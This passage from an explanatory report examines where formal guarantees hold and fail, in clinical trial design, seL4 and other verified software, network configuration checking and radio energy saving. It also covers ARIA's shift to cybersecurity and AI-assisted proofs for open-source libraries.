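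Some trials have no comparison group, so their false-positive guarantee depends on a background response rate estimated from other patients. One of the two-stage designs that Manathunga verified gives a drug to 9 patients, stops if none respond, and otherwise adds 15 more. The trial counts as positive if more than 2 of the 24 respond. If 5% of patients would respond without an effective drug, the false-positive rate is 9.3%, within the design's limit of 10%. But if the trial happens to enrol patients of whom 10% would respond anyway, the same formula gives 36%.

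Computer models could bring the same weakness into larger trials. The Academy of Medical Sciences (2025) lists digital twins and synthetic control arms, which replace some or all of the comparison patients, among the technologies that could save costs and reduce the burden on patients. They could, but random assignment would no longer account for the difference between the groups. Researchers at the University of Oxford found that even advanced AI could not reliably reproduce trial results from routine health records, and that the information in the records mattered more than the algorithm.

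The 5% is also easy to misread. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 10 work, and their trials detect 80% of those that do. On average they get 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones, so over a third of the positive results are wrong. If AI made trials so cheap that companies tested far less promising drugs, that share would rise, even though the 5% guarantee still held for every trial.

### What needs a fitted model

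*Power* is the probability that a trial detects a real effect. Suppose researchers expect a drug to lower blood pressure by 5 points, individual results typically vary by 10 points, and each group has 63 patients. A standard approximation gives the following:

| Real effect | Chance of a positive result |
|---|---|
| 5 points, as planned | 80% |
| 4 points | 61% |
| 2.5 points | 29% |
| None | 5% |

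Only the last row is guaranteed without knowing anything about the drug. In another of Manathunga's examples, Lean verified that 36 patients per group is the smallest equal group size that gives at least 80% power if 10% of untreated and 40% of treated patients respond. But Lean cannot verify the 40%, which is what the trial is meant to find out.

Recruitment and dropout in a clinical trial depend on how people behave. Stricter entry rules may make the patients more alike, which helps to reveal an effect, but they also leave fewer people to recruit. More hospital visits give better measurements but may cause more patients to drop out. Records of earlier trials help to estimate recruitment and dropout, though a rival trial opening nearby can make those estimates wrong.

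Modellers also fit the relation between dose and harm to data, often from very few people. If none of six patients has a serious reaction to a dose, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Even if none of 300 patients develops liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 100.

Randomisation makes a trial's conclusion more reliable but does not protect the participants from harm. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after taking an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. Staff had dosed the volunteers minutes apart, too quickly to see how the first reacted before treating the next. A rule that only one volunteer receives a new drug on the first day would limit such harm even if nobody could predict the drug's effects, as long as the reaction appears within a day.

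| Feature | Limiting false positives | Predicting power, recruitment and dropout | Choosing safe doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Has it | In part | In part |
| Measurement | In part | In part | In part |
| Actions | Has it | Has it | In part |
| Simulators | Has it | Only appears to | Only appears to |
| People | In part | Lacks it | In part |

The simulator for false positives is trustworthy because it only repeats the trial's random assignment, which a computer can do exactly. Dosing is rated only "in part" on the check for actions because nobody can take back a dose once a patient has swallowed it.

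### What an AI designer would change

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, describes a system that compares trial designs by power, sample size, endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures), entry rules, locations, cost and the burden on participants. These choices affect everything in the table above. An AI would set the number of tests and their thresholds directly, but it would have to estimate how its choices affect power, recruitment, dropout and patient safety.

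The false-positive guarantee holds even if the AI is opaque, as long as a separate program checks the finished plan before the first result comes in and the researchers follow the plan. The other estimates have no such protection. For example, an AI that compares thousands of designs in a simulator will tend to choose one whose power the simulator overstates.

Current language models are also unreliable at designing early trials. *TrialDesignBench* (2026) tested them on Phase I trials, which look for a tolerable dose, and none matched the reference designs. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because the reference designs follow one expert workflow and another expert might reasonably choose differently, but the models could also be confidently wrong.

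Translating a plan into a form that a program can check also risks misinterpreting it. Manathunga encoded part of a plan for an AstraZeneca trial in chronic lung disease. Neither the plan nor the trial protocol stated whether a higher score on one symptom scale was good or bad, so Manathunga listed "higher is better" as an assumption. If that is wrong, the program checks the wrong hypothesis. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) had two language-model agents formalise the entry rules of real trials. The verifier could accept their work even when it contained trivial shortcuts, so acceptance did not show that both agents had understood a rule in the same way.

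### What regulators ask for, and what ARIA's project has produced

Regulators pay particular attention to *adaptive* trials, whose design changes as results come in. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) summarises two guidance documents. In its 2019 guidance, the FDA asks companies to fix the whole adaptation rule in advance, simulate the trial under a range of plausible scenarios, including one in which the drug has no effect, and quantify any change in the false-positive rate. In its E20 guideline, the international council that harmonises drug regulation places particular emphasis on simulating trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better.

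These simulations test the statistical design, not the biology. If the true false-positive rate is 5%, 10,000 simulated trials will usually estimate it to within about 0.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from a rate of 14%, but only in the simulated scenarios.

For example, suppose a useless drug goes to 50 of the first 100 patients, and 40% of both groups recover. Early results happen to look good, so the drug goes to 80 of the next 100. These patients are less ill, and 60% of both groups recover. Overall, 52% of patients on the drug recover, compared with 46% of the others, because more of the healthier patients received it. A simulation in which the mix of patients never changes would miss this bias. Comparing patients only with others who joined in the same period removes it.

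Rules for AI itself are less settled. In 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a pilot programme for using AI to optimise early-phase trials. Lindus Health's *An AI pilot is only as good as the data pipeline underneath* argues that both the company developing the drug and the contractor running the trial should be accountable for the AI.

Lindus Health, which runs trials for drug developers, is working with Nobuko Yoshida's research group at Oxford on ARIA's trial-design project. In announcing the project, Lindus Health (2025) promised a system that would recommend good practice to researchers with "verifiable safety guarantees", but did not specify whether the guarantees would cover false positives, power or harm to patients. The project appears to have published no model, proof or test results, so it does not yet provide evidence that the harder guarantees are possible.

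## Software and computer networks as the comparison case

Researchers can model the random assignment in a clinical trial exactly, because they run it themselves. Almost every part of a software system has the same advantage. People write every instruction in a program and every rule of its language, so most of the world model exists before anyone tries to prove anything about the program.

### Why a program is nearly its own world model

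Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking in the middle, discarding the wrong half and repeating. The program calculates

middle = (low + high) ÷ 2.

A binary search program finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the range that could contain it. It calculates the middle position by adding the range's lowest and highest positions, low and high, and halving the sum. In ordinary arithmetic the middle always lies between low and high, and the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a proof that such a program is correct. But a standard whole number in Java can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If low and high are both 1,500,000,000, Java calculates their sum as −1,294,967,296, and the program looks for an item at a negative position. Java's library contained this mistake for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program.

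The error was in the world model, where integers had no maximum size. Java's published rules specify exactly what happens when a sum is too large, so correcting the model required no experiment. A proof from those rules fails at this line, but succeeds if the line is changed to low + (high − low) ÷ 2. An engineer who wants an equally exact fact about a reactor's cooler has to measure it, and measure it again when scale builds up.

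Software does nearly as well on the other checks. A debugger can read every byte of a program's memory, while the tank's operator has to allow for gauge error. The program can do only what its instructions permit. Anyone can run a second copy as a simulator, and the same input and starting memory will give the same result every time, unless the program depends on timing or other programs.

In its August 2024 call, ARIA described verified software as "highly suitable", with the world model implicit in the logic of the specification. It still left software out, because it wanted to change people's minds about what is possible and thought the AI community already accepted this application as possible and valuable.

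### What seL4's developers proved and what they assumed

A kernel is the core program of an operating system, and it controls every other program's access to memory and hardware. The seL4 project has proved that about 10,000 lines of its kernel's C code do exactly what the specification describes. For some configurations, it has also proved that the machine code matches the C, and that one application cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or obtain its confidential information without permission.

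seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The main items are these:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct (in the ARM version) | A mistake corrupts data as the processor enters or leaves the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code set the kernel up properly | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
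| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A chip is faulty, or a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory |
| The code manages the processor's caches correctly | The processor uses an out-of-date copy of some data |
| No other device misuses its direct access to memory | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | A program works out a secret from how long something takes |

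The project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including start-up code and code that relied on assumptions about hardware and compilers, all of which the project had listed as places where errors could occur.

That record comes from seL4's own developers, but they also cite an outside test of another verified program, the C compiler CompCert. Researchers tested it on random programs, using six processor-years of computing. They found no errors in its middle stages, where compilers rearrange code to make it faster, though they found errors there in every other compiler they tested. The errors they found in CompCert were outside the proof. One arose because the model of the processor omitted the maximum size of a number inside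 an instruction.

Software teams can also prove something they previously assumed. The proof first published in *seL4* depended on the compiler being correct. Configurations with binary verification no longer need that assumption, because an automatic tool checks the compiler's output against the C code. A water company has no comparable way to rule out burst mains. Even seL4's proof will always depend on some assumption about the physical machine, as its developers acknowledge.

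### Attackers and the boundary around them

An attacker could gain by breaking almost any item on seL4's list. Strategic behaviour is the main problem in computer security, and past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones because attackers look for cases that have never come up.

The usual model of an attacker is nondeterministic, meaning that the attacker can send any input. A 10-byte message can take 2⁸⁰ forms, and testing them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years. A proof can cover them all at once, for example by showing that the program always checks a message's length before copying it.

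This approach failed for the town's water once the assumed peak draw passed 320 m³ an hour, because the company has to supply whatever people take. A program, by contrast, can reject a bad message with almost no computation. It loses this advantage if its specification promises a service. If a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and an attacker sends 100,000, customers will have to wait however good the code is, and the owner will need more server capacity, just as the water company would need a bigger pump.

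"Any input" also means only input through the channels in the model. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the right one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It provably accepts only the right password. If the password has eight lower-case letters, an attacker who sees only "yes" or "no" may need 26⁸ guesses, or about 209 billion. An attacker who can also time the answer precisely can work out the letters one at a time, and needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses.

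Comparing all eight letters every time closes that leak, but processors have others, and manufacturers don't publish enough detail for anyone to model them all. The seL4 confidentiality proof covers the information a program can get from data stored in the kernel, but not from timing.

Attackers can break hardware assumptions too. Cosmic rays flip bits of memory at a measurable rate. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can flip bits deliberately by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip, and within a year others had used this to take control of a computer. A failure rate based on cosmic rays would therefore have been accurate only while nobody was trying to cause errors.

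The best evidence about a boundary therefore comes from people who try to get round it. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. This result is valuable, but it shows only that the boundary was well chosen for those testers and their methods. A later attacker may know a method they didn't.

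### Telecommunications: two tasks, two verdicts

ARIA's 2024 call listed three telecommunications tasks: directing radio beams so that transmitters use less energy, managing the capacity of the links behind them, and planning new networks. Another task, checking a network's configuration, is much closer to software.

#### Checking a configuration

Routers and firewalls handle each packet of data by following a list of rules. Suppose a hospital's firewall applies the first rule that matches:

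1. Allow packets from the offices to servers 0–127.
2. Block packets to server 77, which holds patient records.
3. Block everything else.

The administrator wrote rule 2 to protect the records, but a packet from the offices to server 77 matches rule 1 first and gets through. A checker can find this without trying all 256 servers, because the rules distinguish only three groups for packets from the offices: server 77, the rest of 0–127, and 128–255. Rules on real networks commonly refer to 104 bits of each packet, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, but these also fall into far fewer groups. Amazon and Microsoft have used checkers of this kind on their cloud networks for years.

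The model is finite and exact, and it rests on few assumptions. The routers must run the configuration that the checker read and follow their documented rules, and there must be no unrecorded cables. The checker also has to work. In October 2021 a maintenance command cut the links between Facebook's data centres, and its services were down for about six hours. Facebook had a tool for stopping dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

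#### Saving energy in a radio network

A phone company can save electricity by putting some transmitters to sleep when traffic is light. Suppose two transmitters cover a district, each can carry 100 units of traffic, and a sleeping one takes 3 minutes to wake. If traffic never grows by more than 10 units a minute, the second transmitter can sleep safely while traffic is at most

100 − 3 × 10 = 70.

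If a concert ends and traffic jumps by 80 units within those 3 minutes, the limit is 20. If the crowd can add more than 100 units, the transmitter can never sleep. The limit therefore depends on a forecast of how many people will gather and how they will use their phones, and next year's largest crowd could be bigger than last year's. Signal strength is also uncertain. The physics of radio waves is well known, but how much of a signal reaches a phone depends on walls, trees and the user's body, so engineers rely on fitted formulas.

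A good fallback is to wake every transmitter, which uses some extra electricity. The company can also keep one transmitter awake in every area and reserve part of its capacity for emergency calls. Guaranteeing that emergency calls get through requires a much less precise forecast than guaranteeing fast video for everyone.

The table gives the verdicts in the same terms as before, and separates two claims about software.

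| Feature | Program never crashes on any input | Program keeps secrets from others on the same machine | Checking a network's configuration | Saving energy in a radio network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Has it | In part | Has it | In part |
| Measurement | Has it | Only appears to | Has it | In part |
| Actions | Has it | In part | Has it | Has it |
| Simulators | Has it | Only appears to | Has it | In part |
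| People | Has it | Only appears to | In part | In part |

### Why ARIA put cybersecurity first

ARIA left software out in 2024 but now puts it first. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple from 28 November 2025, announced the first step, which was to cancel a plan to fund specialised machine-learning research and move the £18m to ARIA's mathematical tools. ARIA later dropped the second round of physical applications, and Ammann's thesis of May 2026 made cybersecurity the initial focus. Energy, transport, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature.

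ARIA gave several reasons, starting with the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so he thought general models would soon acquire the skills that the £18m was meant to develop. He also wanted results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. Ammann said a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA added that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available.

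None of this shows that grids or clinical trials failed as domains, and ARIA is letting the existing physical projects run to their scheduled end. Feedback does come faster in software, since a team can attack a firewall again within minutes of changing it, while a bioreactor run takes days or weeks.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet. For the town's water tank, such a firewall could stop an outsider from switching off the pump, but it would not show that the pump can meet the town's demand for water.

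The resulting call opened on 18 May 2026 and closed on 1 July. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports a £20m budget and projects run in eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking what the builders deliver in each sprint. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5m–£3.5m for each building team and £2m–£3m for the attackers. ARIA has not named the winners on its funding page, but says it will announce them "in the coming months". Meanwhile, it is taking further proposals and requires applicants to state their threat models and assumptions clearly.

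### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proof effort has historically grown steeply with the size of a program. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

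The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can miss a one-in-a-trillion input that triggers a bug. The researchers turned each test into a statement about every input, Claude wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepted or rejected it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

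EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 MB. They assume a single-threaded, self-contained program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The guarantee does not cover an application that calls a tested library in a way the test never does.

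The same is true of this library on most servers and laptops, which use x86 or ARM processors and therefore run different machine code. The security firm Zellic is working on that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the firm believes is the first published proof that covers a complete x86 program of this kind running on Linux. Both projects verify machine code directly, so their proofs don't have to assume that the compiler is correct.

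Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years overstates the change, because seL4's proof establishes what the kernel does, while these proofs establish that programs don't crash. The effort required has still fallen, but in a case where the specification took almost no work to write. "Never crashes" means the same thing for every library, and volunteers had already written the tests.

### When the specification is not free

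Suppose a bank's program must move £30 from one account to another, and the specification requires only that the two balances add up to the same total as before. A program that moves the £30 in the wrong direction satisfies this specification, and so does one that does nothing. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, warns that proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

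Such mistakes are common even among specialists. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark for program verification and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors that break a program's implicit rules, such as a web shop showing one customer another's invoices. These errors don't crash the program, so automated tools that catch memory errors seldom detect them. To detect the invoice error, somebody first has to write down who may see what.

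Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs suit AI well because a small checker rejects any invalid one, so it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense along the way. No such checker exists to test whether a model or specification fits the world. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that checking this fit is now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but they draw on other people's tests. In one, researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Claude returned little more than the textbook version of the method Etcd is based on. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real code.

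In another, subtler example of theirs, an AI had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. The same could happen with the tank if its assumption list required demand to be both below 100 and above 120 m³ an hour. A verifier would then pass every controller, including one that never started the pump.

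People can look for such faults by auditing the assumptions separately. The Ethereum Foundation did this for a proof about a virtual RISC-V machine, and its list of the proof's assumptions includes the authors' own translation of the official RISC-V description. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but notes that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

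As proofs have become easier to produce, much of the difficulty has moved to the model and the specification. Some remains in the proofs, since Anthropic also published specifications for programs that it could not prove. In software, AI can also help with part of the work on models and specifications. Anthropic's project included a verified interpreter for part of Python. To check that its specification matched real Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. An attacker would not choose programs at random, but few physical domains allow even this much testing. Evidence on how often mains burst still takes years to collect, even though a computer can check the tank's proof in an instant.
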